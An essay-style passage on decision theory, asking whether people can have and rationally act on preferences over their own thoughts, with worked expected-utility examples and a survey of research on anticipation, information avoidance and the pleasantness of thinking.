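# Preferences over One's Own Thoughts and Rational Choice among Thoughts

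## Thoughts, preferences and expected utility

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what it is rational for that agent to choose. Its standard examples are choices about the external world, such as whether to carry an umbrella or which horse to back. But people also care about their own thoughts. They would rather not dwell on an old humiliation, and they sometimes plan a whole evening to avoid thinking about a subject. This raises the questions of whether decision theory can accommodate such preferences and whether anyone can choose a thought the way she chooses to carry an umbrella.

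Consider a woman who had a biopsy on Monday and will hear the result on Friday. Nothing she does can change the result, and she would rather not think about it. Does she prefer not having the thought, or does she only want the tumour to be benign? If she does prefer not having it, how should that preference affect what she decides to do on Wednesday evening? And can she choose not to have the thought, as she can choose not to go out? These questions have separate answers. She may care a great deal whether the thought comes even if she can't control it, just as people have preferences about the weather.

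A thought here is an episode of thinking, in which one agent has a certain content in mind at a certain time. If it crosses the woman's mind at nine o'clock that the tumour may be malignant, and again at eleven, she has had two thoughts with the same content. The content is what the agent thinks or thinks about, and her husband and her surgeon can have thoughts with that content too. A standing attitude is a lasting mental state, such as a belief or an intention. Her belief that the result comes on Friday lasts even when she isn't thinking about it. She would like to be rid of the episodes but keep the belief, so that she gets to the clinic on time. Her hope that the tumour is benign is about her body rather than her thoughts.

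### What a preference is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation in which an agent ranks one thing above another. An agent who ranks neither above the other is indifferent. Decision theorists usually add that a rational agent can compare any two items being ranked (completeness) and that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C (transitivity).

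Theorists have long disagreed about what sort of fact a preference is. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage wanted decisions between acts to settle what a person prefers, at least in principle, and distrusted answers to introspective questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers now take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices. The difference matters in practice for preferences over thoughts. If a person cannot choose whether a thought comes, an observer has to infer whether she prefers to have it from her choices among things that make it more or less likely. On the judgment view, she can have the preference without being able to choose the thought, just as people can rank the prizes in a lottery without being able to choose which one comes up.

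People have a final preference for something when they prefer it for its own sake, and an instrumental preference when they prefer it because of what it leads to. Suppose the woman minds the thought only because it keeps her awake. Then her preference is instrumental, and a sleeping pill would serve her as well as distraction. To find out whether she also has a final preference, one would have to compare two evenings in which her sleep and everything else she cares about are the same, but the thought occurs in only one. In practice the two kinds of preference are usually mixed, and she may not know how much of hers is final.

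An agent's utility function ranks outcomes, which are ways things may turn out, described in every respect the agent cares about. An option is something the agent can bring about by deciding to, and so can compare with alternatives. Whether she prefers not to have the thought depends on how she ranks outcomes, but she can choose not to have it only if that is one of her options.

### Expected utility

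A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(s) × u(A(s))

Here s ranges over states of the world, which the agent does not control and may be uncertain about. P(s) is her probability for state s, and A(s) is the outcome of option A in that state. In *Three kinds of preference*, Schwarz states the rule linking the formula to preference: a rational agent prefers X to Y if and only if X has greater expected utility than Y.

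An example with invented numbers shows how a thought affects expected utility. On Wednesday the woman can stay at home or go to the cinema. If she doesn't think about the biopsy, an evening at home is worth 10 to her and the cinema 8. If she does, home is worth 2 and the cinema 3. She estimates a 0.2 chance that the thought will come wherever she is, a 0.5 chance that it will come only if she stays at home, and a 0.3 chance that it won't come at all.

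| | Comes anywhere (0.2) | Comes only at home (0.5) | Stays away (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7.0 |
| Home | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4.4 |

She should go to the cinema. The thought has reversed the ranking of her two options, although it isn't an option itself. She doesn't have to calculate the expected utilities, and doing so would be self-defeating because she would have to think about the biopsy. Expected utility is a way to assess decisions, not a procedure the agent must follow, a point the Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* makes about the theory in general.

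### Three accounts of what preferences range over

The formula takes the utilities as given. Decision theorists have three well-known ways of deriving them, each from preferences over a different kind of object.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took preferences to range over lotteries, which assign known probabilities to outcomes. They required these preferences to satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that if an agent ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence means that if she ranks B at least as high as A, she keeps that ranking when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third prize. They proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function represents her as maximising expected utility. The function is unique except for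 the choice of zero and unit.

A thought enters this framework as part of a prize. The theorem doesn't restrict what the prizes may be, so the method for measuring utility works as well for a troubled evening as for a holiday. The woman's best outcome is being home without the thought, and her worst is being home with it. If the cinema without the thought is exactly as good to her as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of the best outcome and a 1/4 chance of the worst, its utility is three quarters of the way up the scale, which is 8 on a scale from 2 to 10. The cinema with the thought has a utility of 3, which means it is as good to her as a lottery with only a 1/8 chance of the best outcome and a 7/8 chance of the worst. The method can therefore measure how much she minds the thought, provided she can make these comparisons.

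Most decisions, unlike lotteries, don't come with given probabilities. Savage therefore defined preferences over acts, where an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. The table above has this form. He derived both a probability function for the states and a utility function for the outcomes from preferences over acts that satisfy his axioms. He calls an outcome a "consequence" and explains it as "anything that may happen to the person", which clearly includes a passing thought. He suggests that consequences might be called states of the person, as opposed to states of the world, and his examples range from money and health to the approval of friends and the will of God.

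In Savage's framework, the thought appears both in the outcomes the woman cares about and in the states she is uncertain about. Savage requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes. Since outcomes have to mention whatever matters to the agent, one of these functions assigns "an evening at home without the thought" to the state in which the thought comes wherever she is. No such act is possible, and it is hard to see what it would mean to have a preference about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty with drinks and weather: someone who likes lemonade only on hot days needs outcomes that mention the heat, and must then rank an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold. The problem arises even without thoughts, but including them in the outcomes creates more of these impossible acts.

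Savage saw another danger in defining outcomes broadly. A pilot might risk his life in a stunt for no visible gain. If he needs to convince his colleagues of his courage, we can count that as a benefit, which makes the stunt rational under the theory. We can do the same if he needs to convince himself, but Savage found this explanation less convincing, and he warned that strained reinterpretations invite the charge of making the theory tautological. The charge applies to any explanation that cites a private thought, but it is weaker when the supposed preference must also explain other choices. If the woman goes to the cinema to keep the thought away, she should also pick a gripping film over a slow one, other things equal.

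Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, drops the division between acts, states and outcomes. Preferences range over propositions, and the agent has both a degree of belief in a proposition and a degree of desire for its truth. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the different ways in which it could be true, each weighted by its probability given p:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

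An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. This definition suits thoughts well, because "I think about the biopsy tonight" is a proposition that the woman can find more or less likely and more or less welcome. The theory leaves open whether she can make it true or false. Suppose she and an outsider both judge her as likely to go out as to stay in. With the numbers above, the proposition that she has the thought tonight then has a desirability of about 2.2, and its negation has a desirability of about 8.5. She also does not have to rank impossible combinations, since the theory covers only propositions to which she gives some probability.

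But a figure of this kind measures how welcome the proposition would be as news. Suppose the woman tends to brood on evenings when her symptoms are worse. Learning that she will brood tonight would then be bad news even if brooding did her no harm. Schwarz distinguishes an evidential preference, a judgment that it is better if X is the case than if Y is, from a causal preference, a judgment that it would be better if X were the case than if Y were. The two coincide for propositions specific enough to settle everything the agent cares about. So to learn whether the thought itself matters to her, one should compare propositions that hold fixed her symptoms, her sleep and everything else she cares about, and differ only in the thought.

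### The value of information

Many thoughts come from learning something. In expected utility theory, the value of a piece of information is the expected utility of deciding after learning it, minus the expected utility of deciding without it. Suppose a walker gives rain a probability of 0.4. Taking an umbrella gives her a utility of 7 whatever the weather, and going without gives 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. With no forecast, going without has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she takes the umbrella and gets 7. With a perfect forecast, she takes it only on wet days, and her expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. The forecast is therefore worth 8.8 − 7 = 1.8 to her.

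The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative value for a rational agent. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back through Savage's book to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and to a note by Frank Ramsey. Ramsey's note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), appeared sixty years after his death.

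Good's agent has several acts to choose from, a set of hypotheses Hᵢ about the world, and the offer of an experiment with possible results Eₖ. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true, and let

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) × uᵢⱼ

be the contribution that act Aⱼ makes to expected utility through the cases in which the result is Eₖ. Someone who decides at once has to pick one act for all the results, and gets the largest of the totals. Someone who looks can pick the best act for each result, and gets the total of the largest contributions:

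Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

A walker can check a perfect forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it contributes 2.8 to her expected utility from the rainy cases and 4.2 from the dry ones, for a total of 7. Going without contributes 0 and 6, for a total of 6. She can therefore expect at most 7 if she decides at once, but 8.8 if she looks first, because she can then take the umbrella only when it will rain (2.8 + 6).

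As Torsell notes, the gain is strict unless the same acts are best whatever the result. Suppose the walker's forecast is sometimes wrong, but equally reliable in wet and dry weather. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, she will trust a dry forecast, and her expected utility rises to 7.88. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, going without an umbrella after a dry forecast has an expected utility of only about 6.9, so she carries the umbrella regardless and the forecast is worth nothing. The theorem shows only that looking at the forecast does not lower her expected utility. Looking may still turn out badly on the day, since a forecast can mislead.

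The result holds only under several conditions. Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now* that "free" evidence must involve nothing the agent counts as a cost, including time (and so the cost of thinking), and that looking must not affect the events on which the success of her acts depends. She must also revise her probabilities by conditionalisation, which means that her new probability for a hypothesis is her old probability for it given what she has learned. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires.

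The utility uᵢⱼ is indexed by the act and the hypothesis, but not by what the agent has learned. Good therefore assumes that an act in a given state of the world is worth the same to her whether or not she is informed. This assumption can fail when she has preferences about her own thoughts. Suppose the walker hates knowing that rain is coming, so that a forecast of rain lowers her utility by L before she leaves the house. The value of the perfect forecast then drops from 1.8 to 1.8 − 0.4L, which is negative when L exceeds 4.5.

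One can say of such a case that the forecast was never free, so the theorem is true but does not apply to her. Savage suggested this for a patient who declines to learn whether his illness is mortal, though he granted that it may seem forced. Or one can say that the utilities depend on being informed, so a premise of the proof is false. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the second is more explicit about where the loss comes from. Schwarz (2021), in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, illustrates the second description with a reader who can look up the ending of a crime novel before deciding whether to read the novel or a biography. Knowing the ending would spoil the novel, whoever the villain is.

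## Whether a preference can have one's own thought as its object

The calculations above treat a thought like any other part of an evening that a person might rank. The argument for this is that preferences range over propositions, and "I am now thinking about my debts" is a contingent proposition, true at some times and false at others. An agent can be better or worse off by her own standards if it is true, so she can rank it against other propositions, including its negation.

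Most philosophers agree that preferences range over propositions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but economists usually take people to rank bundles of goods. How someone ranks goods, however, depends on what she needs them for. She may prefer wood to bricks if she needs a fire, and bricks to wood if she needs a wall. She is ranking the results she can get from the goods, and some of the results people want are thoughts. For example, a debtor may buy whisky to take her mind off her debt.

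The word "now" complicates the example, because nobody can consider whether she is now thinking about her debts without thinking about them. She will therefore find the proposition true whenever she checks. If she is certain that it is true, she gives its negation zero probability, so she can't rank the negation in Jeffrey's theory. But in the morning she can rank "I will think about my debts tonight", because it is still uncertain. She can also judge that it would be better if she were not thinking about her debts now, just as someone who is certain that it is raining can judge that it would be better if it were dry.

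A person can prefer to have a thought for its own sake, and not only for the feelings it produces. Imagine a widower who wants to think about his wife every day, although it makes him sad. If he would regard an equally sad day without any thought of her as worse, his preference for the thought is final. Such a preference would be a counterexample to the claim that people mind only the feelings that thoughts produce, which would make the debtor's preference not to think about her debts merely instrumental.

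### Preferring to think that p and preferring that p

A preference about a thought is easy to confuse with a preference about what the thought is about. Suppose a man wants his former wife to be happy but would rather not think about it. His utilities, again invented, are these:

| | The thought that she is happy crosses his mind | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| She is happy | 6 | 10 |
| She is unhappy | 0 | 4 |

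He is better off by 6 if she is happy, whether or not he has the thought that she is happy. He is better off by 4 without that thought, whether or not she is happy. So he prefers that she be happy, and he prefers not to think that she is.

A measure of how welcome the thought is as news can still mix up the two preferences. Suppose he thinks the probability that she is happy is 0.5. Friends talk about her, so the thought will cross his mind with probability 0.9 if she is happy and 0.1 if she isn't. The proposition that he will have the thought then has a desirability of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4, and its negation has a desirability of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. He would welcome the news that he will have a thought he would be better off without, because it is a sign that she is happy.

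### Preferring one thing to another

Mulligan, in *Is preference primitive?*, argues that people have preferences for objects as well as for states of affairs. One of his examples, from a poem by Wisława Szymborska, is her preference for Dickens over Dostoevsky. The logician Georg Henrik von Wright suspected that such preferences come down to preferences between states of affairs, so that preferring apples to pears may just be preferring to taste apples. Mulligan replies that someone who would rather live in Sweden than in France can sensibly explain this by saying that she prefers Sweden, and a preference can't be the same as the one it explains. He admits that her liking for Sweden may have grown out of things she did there, but argues that it can still motivate her later preferences.

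Someone might prefer the thought of the sea to the thought of the office in this way, ranking the two contents as she would rank two paintings. Her preference that she think about the sea tonight would then be based on a preference for an object. This is compatible with the argument from propositions, which requires only that people can rank propositions, not that they rank nothing else. Expected utility theory would still require the proposition, because it may be 70 per cent likely that she will think about the sea tonight, but the sea itself has no probability.

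Mulligan also distinguishes preferring *to do* one thing rather than another from preferring *that* one thing be the case rather than another. "She prefers to think about the sea" describes thinking as an action, whereas "she prefers that she think about the sea" leaves open how the thought comes about. Similarly, an insomniac may prefer that her mind be blank by midnight without believing she can make it blank. The argument supports only this second kind of preference.

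### Preferences over preferences

Philosophers have long accepted that people have preferences about their own preferences. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it. Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" (1974) treats an agent's preferring one thing to another as something she can rank. Amartya Sen suggested in "Rational Fools" (1977) that a person can rank whole preference rankings, and might place a more moral one above the one she acts on. If an agent can rank the proposition "I prefer smoking to abstaining", there is little reason to deny that she can also rank "I am thinking about smoking".

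A preference about a thought is not usually a higher-order preference, because a thought is an episode and a preference is a standing attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a daydreamer who would prefer not to prefer what he can't have. If he dreams of becoming a concert pianist, he might want to be rid of the ambition, or he might only want to stop thinking about it in meetings, which he could do while keeping the ambition for life. Philosophers also use higher-order preferences to criticise lower-order ones. Someone who prefers not to prefer smoking is criticising her own preference. A debtor who would rather not think about her debts is not, because the thought she wants to avoid isn't a preference.

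A preference about a mental episode is close to a preference about a preference when the episode is itself a moment of preferring. Mulligan holds that such moments exist and may start a lasting preference, as a judgment starts a belief. A dieter who hopes not to feel a sudden preference for the cake cares about both an episode and a preference.

Higher-order preferences face a problem that preferences about thoughts seem to escape, because a preference has to keep guiding a person's choices while a thought only has to occur. Elijah Millgram imagined a car salesman who makes himself want the useless extras he sells. When he loses his job, the dealer offers him a car with all of them, but he remembers how he came to want them and decides not to act on the desire. Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine desire. By contrast, a man who pictures the sea to calm himself can remember why he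 is doing it and still have the thought he wanted.

### Whether choices can reveal the preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. On this view, someone prefers apples to oranges if she chooses apples when she could have had oranges. But nobody can offer her a thought the way they can offer her fruit, or observe whether she received it, so it seems that she cannot prefer one thought to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not followed Samuelson. However, Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes the behavioural view as very popular in economics and defends it.

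Thomas Schelling, also an economist, locates consumption in the mind, where much of what people buy ends up. His essay *The Mind as a Consuming Organ* (2011), first published in the 1980s, opens with the night that Lassie died on television. Millions of viewers grieved, although all but the youngest knew that Lassie didn't exist and that the dog who played her was alive, healthy and rich. An observer could have recorded which channel the viewers chose, but would have learned little from this about what they got from watching.

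Those who take preferences to be mental states have a direct reply. On Daniel Hausman's version of the view, to prefer A to B is to judge A better, taking everything relevant into account, and people can judge one thought better than another even if they cannot buy either. Franz Dietrich and Christian List hold that a state counts as a preference because of its role in explaining choices. On their view, a preference about a thought must be connected with behaviour, but the connection can be indirect, as with the biopsy patient's trip to the cinema.

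The behavioural view needn't exclude thoughts either. As Thoma describes it, the view covers what people would choose as well as what they do choose, so we can ask whether the debtor would take a pill that kept her debts out of her mind. Thoma also grants that behaviourists must describe the options to fit the agent's beliefs about them. So if the debtor expects the pill to give her an evening without the thought, they could describe taking it as choosing such an evening.

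Measuring the preference is harder. Suppose we see the debtor pay to go out, and infer that thinking about her debts at home would lower her utility by 4 units on average. She may give the thought a 0.5 chance of coming and lose 8 units if it does, or give it a 0.8 chance and lose 5. To separate the probability from the utility, Savage would offer her bets on whether the thought will come. But only she could report whether it came, and betting on the thought would make it more likely to come.

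### Whether any behaviour could then count as rational

Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each exchange she likes. She trades A to a dealer for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves her with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to explain the money-pump argument, a standard argument that rational preferences must be transitive. No utility function over the three stamps can represent her preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

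If we include her thoughts in the outcomes, then swapping A for C gives her C together with the thought that she has got rid of A. We can assign this outcome a utility of 1, do the same for the outcomes of her other two swaps, and assign 0 to keeping a stamp when she could have made the swap. She now maximises utility, and has paid 10 cents for each of three pleasant thoughts. We can do the same for any pattern of choices by adding to each outcome a thought about the rejected alternatives and giving the highest utility to whatever the person picked. Expected utility theory would then fit everything people do, as Savage feared.

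Decision theorists can't avoid the problem by keeping outcomes simple. Thoma drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are available each time, because she has an important meeting on the second day and wants to stay calm. Her choices look inconsistent if the outcomes are just "coffee" and "tea", but not if they include the meeting. Schwarz, in *Posts on: Decision Theory*, observes that many supposed counterexamples to expected utility theory disappear in the same way. One is Sen's polite guest, who takes the second-largest slice of cake. He takes the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but prefers the small slice to the medium if someone else has already taken the large one. His choices make sense once we distinguish taking the medium slice when a larger one is available from taking it when it is the largest left.

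John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) proposes a limit on such distinctions. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The guest has a good reason not to take the largest slice, so that distinction is allowed. The collector has no apparent reason to value stamp A more after swapping B for it than after keeping it instead of taking C. If she has none, the two outcomes are the same, and her preferences are cyclic after all.

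The rule restores content to the theory, but applying it requires first deciding which preferences are rational. Followers of Hume deny that reason can criticise what people want for its own sake, as long as their preferences are consistent. Preferences about thoughts are a difficulty for Broome because many of them are hard to justify. Suppose a man can't bear to think about the number thirteen. If his aversion is irrational, Broome's rule treats an evening with the thought and an otherwise identical evening without it as the same outcome, even though he would pay a good deal for the second.

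Sen was more permissive in "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997), where he argued that people can reasonably care about the act of choosing as well as what they get. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host gives him the most comfortable chair but unwilling to take it himself. Sen therefore lets the description of an outcome include how it came about. The theory still has content, because the guest's concern should also show in his other choices, such as whether he takes the last apple in the bowl.

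A person can't always satisfy preferences of this kind. Schwarz considers someone whose only basic desire is to avoid maximising expected utility, and who is certain that this is what he desires. Arguably, all his options always have the same expected utility, so he maximises it whatever he does and can't get what he wants.

The charge of emptiness is most serious for those who define preferences by choices. If preferences are mental states, the collector either enjoys the thought of having got rid of a stamp or she doesn't. If she doesn't, it is a mistake to attribute the enjoyment to her, however well it fits her choices. A behaviourist can require that she at least notice which stamp she has given up, but she probably does, and noticing is enough for the trick to work.

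### Outcomes that depend on the choice

A more technical difficulty is that Savage's impossible acts also arise when a thought depends on the agent's own choice. Suppose a woman has been putting off a decision about a job offer, and one of the outcomes she cares about is relief at having decided. Savage's theory includes an act that yields this relief in every state, even the state in which the employer withdraws the offer before she decides, and no act could do that. Savage's method also requires us to attach relief at having turned the job down to the act of accepting it, which we can't do because that outcome indicates which act she chose.

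Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have a similar problem. To make sense of people who pay extra for certainty, theorists sometimes distinguish $1,000 for sure from $1,000 won in a gamble. If the first means getting the money without risk, then no lottery can offer it as an uncertain prize. An agent who values the peace of mind that comes with certainty has an intelligible preference, but we can't measure its strength by offering her lotteries with that peace of mind as a prize.

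Savage's derivation of probabilities and utilities from preferences fails, but this doesn't show that people cannot prefer one thought to another or calculate expected utilities for the options they actually have. Jeffrey's theory avoids the impossible acts, but in his theory an agent's preferences don't usually determine a unique probability function.

### How people rate their own thinking

*Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014) reports 11 studies in which participants spent 6 to 15 minutes alone with nothing to do but think. In most of the laboratory studies, students put away their phones and pens, sat in a bare room and tried to entertain themselves with their thoughts. On average they rated their enjoyment close to the middle of a nine-point scale. In another study, the researchers randomly assigned 30 people either to think or to do something else, such as read, listen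 to music or browse the web. Those who did something else rated their enjoyment at 6.9 on average, compared with 3.2 for those who just thought.

In the best-known study, participants first felt an electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid feeling it again. They then spent 15 minutes alone with their thoughts and a button that would deliver the shock. Of the 42 people who had said they would pay to avoid it, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once. One participant pressed the button 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people would rather shock themselves than be alone with their thoughts.

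Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. The middle of the enjoyment scale was labelled "somewhat enjoyable", so an average rating near the middle doesn't show dislike. Most of the 42 participants never pressed the button, and 14 of the 18 who did said they were curious about the shock or its effects. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *Would you fund this movie?*, replied that the participants had already felt the shock, and that people are often wrong about why they do things. They also rejected Fox's appeal to earlier studies in which people found mind-wandering mildly pleasant, because those studies concerned spontaneous thoughts, whereas Wilson's participants were trying to think enjoyable ones.

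Later experiments favour curiosity. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, reasoned that people who only wanted to escape from thinking would choose the mildest shock available. They ran four experiments with 254 people. In the first, participants could press buttons for a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one or one of random strength. Of the 70 participants, 62 shocked themselves, and most of them tried every kind. In another test, people still gave themselves painful shocks when the researchers helped them think of pleasant things, and the results did not differ between those thinking pleasant thoughts and those thinking unpleasant ones.

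The shocks are therefore weak evidence that people dislike thinking, because participants were choosing between 15 minutes of thinking with a shock and 15 minutes without one, not between thinking and a shock. The comparison with reading and music is more informative, although it is small and compares ratings from different people. It suggests that many people would rank these activities above thinking on request, but it does not show which thoughts they would prefer to have.

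People may also care how hard they have to think. In *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) combined 170 studies, covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people, that used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that includes ratings of mental effort and frustration. Tasks that people rated as more effortful also tended to be more frustrating (estimated association 0.85, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). Of the 15 task and participant features that the researchers examined, only region made a significant difference. Effort felt somewhat less unpleasant in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America. The researchers conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant.

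Grund, Roelle and Schmid consider this premature in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (2026). They argue that the question about mental effort measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensively people think, and that it is unclear whether people took up any of the tasks on their own initiative. The results of *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* support the second point, since effort that a task required was associated with negative feelings, while effort that people chose to put in was associated with positive ones.

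David and colleagues themselves ask why millions of people play chess if mental effort is unpleasant. Chess players may enjoy the effort because they have chosen it. Or they may find it unpleasant and still prefer a hard game to an easy one, because they care about playing well or understanding the position more than they mind the strain.

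## Utility functions defined on beliefs and attention

A chess player who dislikes the strain of a hard game but wants to understand the position cares about her own state of mind as well as the result. Economists have built versions of expected utility theory that include states of mind among the outcomes. These theories predict observable behavior, namely which information people seek and which they refuse.

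### Anticipation

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended expected utility theory to agents who have feelings about the future before they know how it will turn out. They map the prizes an agent may receive to psychological states, such as hope and anxiety, and apply the theory's axioms to lotteries over those states instead of over prizes.

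The change matters most for independence, the axiom that an agent's ranking of two prizes stays the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third prize. The usual argument for it is that she will get only one of the prizes, so the third shouldn't affect how she compares the other two. But while she waits to find out which one she gets, she has all the possible prizes in mind, and the third can change how she feels about the others.

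Suppose a competition winner must wait a week for her prize, and her utility is the prize's expected value, minus 3 if she spends the week not knowing what she will get. Prize A is worth 8 to her. Gamble B gives her a 0.9 chance of a prize worth 10 and otherwise nothing, so its utility is 9 − 3 = 6, and she prefers A. Now suppose the organisers will toss a coin at the end of the week and give her nothing if it lands tails. A's utility is then 4 − 3 = 1 and B's is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. She now prefers B because she will be anxious whichever she chooses, and this reversal violates independence.

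If the organisers toss the coin before the week begins and tell her how it landed, she goes back to preferring A. She then has a half chance of a calm week followed by A and a half chance of a calm week followed by nothing, which averages 4. With B in place of A, the average is 3. She is now comparing lotteries over whole weeks, including her feelings, and will live through only one of those weeks, so the usual argument for independence applies again. Caplin and Leahy therefore require independence for lotteries over psychological states but let it fail for lotteries over prizes.

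Caplin and Leahy also show that anticipation can make people inconsistent over time. The competition winner takes A at the start of the week to spare herself the anxiety. By the last day the waiting is over, and she would swap A, which is worth 8, for B, which is now worth 9. But if she knows all along that she can and will swap, she will be anxious all week. They use an example from portfolio theory to argue that such feelings could affect asset prices.

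The same approach puts a value on finding out early. Suppose a job applicant thinks she will get good news with probability p, and the utility of her anticipation is √p. If p is 0.5, not knowing gives her a utility of √0.5, or about 0.71. Finding out moves p to 1 or 0 with equal probability, so it gives her 0.5 on average. She will refuse the news, even if it is free, unless the better decisions it allows add more than about 0.21 to her expected utility.

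| Utility of anticipation | Not knowing (p = 0.5) | Finding out, on average | Gain from finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| √p | 0.71 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| p | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| p² | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 |

With √p, even a modest hope is worth a lot, so she has more to lose from bad news than to gain from good news. With p², hope is worth little until she is nearly certain, and she would pay to hear early. Neither case contradicts Good's theorem, which assumes that utilities don't depend on what the agent knows.

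People do refuse free and useful news. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, cite a 1998 study by Lerman and colleagues of people who had given blood for a genetic test of their susceptibility to breast cancer. More than 40 per cent declined to hear the results. But a refusal doesn't prove that someone cares about her state of mind. Economists have also explained refusals by a lack of self-control. A smoker trying to quit might prefer not to learn that smoking is less dangerous than she thinks, because she expects the news to weaken her resolve.

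### What beliefs alone cannot explain

Theorists can choose the curve that relates probability to utility, so one might suspect that they can fit any behaviour. In the lecture slides *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, Caplin (2011) recalls becoming "obsessed with testability". Eliaz and Spiegler found a different problem, which is that no curve fits some of the behaviour that economists hoped to explain in this way.

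Their agent starts with a prior probability for each state of the world, chooses a source of information, and revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule. She can't simply decide to believe something pleasant. Her utility is a continuous function u of the beliefs she ends up with, so choosing a source amounts to choosing a lottery over beliefs:

U(p, Q) = Σⱼ Pr(sⱼ | p, Q) × u(zⱼ)

Here p is her prior, Q is the source, sⱼ is a message she may receive, and zⱼ is what she will believe if she receives it.

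Under Bayes' rule, the average of the beliefs a person might hold after learning something, weighted by their probabilities, equals her current belief. Suppose the woman waiting for a biopsy result thinks it 70 per cent likely that her tumour is benign. If she finds out, she has a 0.7 chance of becoming certain that it is benign and a 0.3 chance of becoming certain that it isn't. Her expected confidence that it is benign is therefore still 0.7, so she can't expect the result to make her more hopeful.

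As a result, what a person wants to be true may make no difference to what she wants to know. Suppose the job applicant has a rival whose utility is √p − 3p. He would rather be certain that she will fail (0) than that she will succeed (−2), the opposite of her ranking. At p = 0.5, not knowing is worth about −0.79 to him and finding out is worth −1 on average, so he loses 0.21 by finding out, just as she does. Their losses are equal because the extra term, −3p, has the same average whatever source he consults. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that two people can disagree completely about which state is desirable and still have the same attitude to information.

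They also consider a patient who prefers more accurate tests when she is fairly sure she is healthy, but less accurate ones when she is fairly sure she is ill. No utility function over beliefs can represent her. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure she is healthy and can have either a perfect test or one that always detects the illness but gives a false alarm to 1 per cent of healthy people. Taking the perfect test amounts to taking the imperfect one and then, if there is an alarm, finding out the truth. After an alarm, she would think herself only about 16 per cent likely to be healthy, so she would rather not find out. She should therefore choose the imperfect test from the start, which contradicts the assumption that she prefers accuracy when she is fairly sure she is healthy.

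No curve can represent a patient who prefers the more accurate of any two tests when she is probably healthy and the less accurate of any two when she is probably ill. But a curve that bends one way at low probabilities of illness and the other way at high ones can represent a patient who accepts a perfect test when she is probably healthy and refuses it when she is probably ill.

Eliaz and Spiegler see three ways to keep the idea that beliefs matter in themselves. Theorists could give up expected utility, let utility depend on the prior as well as on the new belief, or give up Bayes' rule. Eliaz and Spiegler favour the third option, and some economists have since adopted it by assuming that people hold more optimistic beliefs than their evidence supports until they learn the truth.

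### Adding attention to beliefs

Another remedy is to define utility on attention as well as beliefs. The biopsy patient goes to the cinema to take her mind off the tumour, not to change her opinion about whether it is benign. A utility function defined on beliefs alone can't explain why she goes, because her beliefs are the same whether she thinks about the tumour all evening or not at all.

In *Information Gaps*, Golman and Loewenstein (2018) therefore define utility on beliefs and attention together. They represent what an agent might think about as questions, each with a set of possible answers. A question is activated if she is paying it some attention and latent if she isn't. An activated question whose answer she doesn't know is an information gap. Her cognitive state is a pair (π, w), where π gives her probabilities for the answers and w gives the weight of her attention to each question.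 Latent questions have a weight of zero, so the many things she doesn't know and doesn't think about don't affect how she feels.

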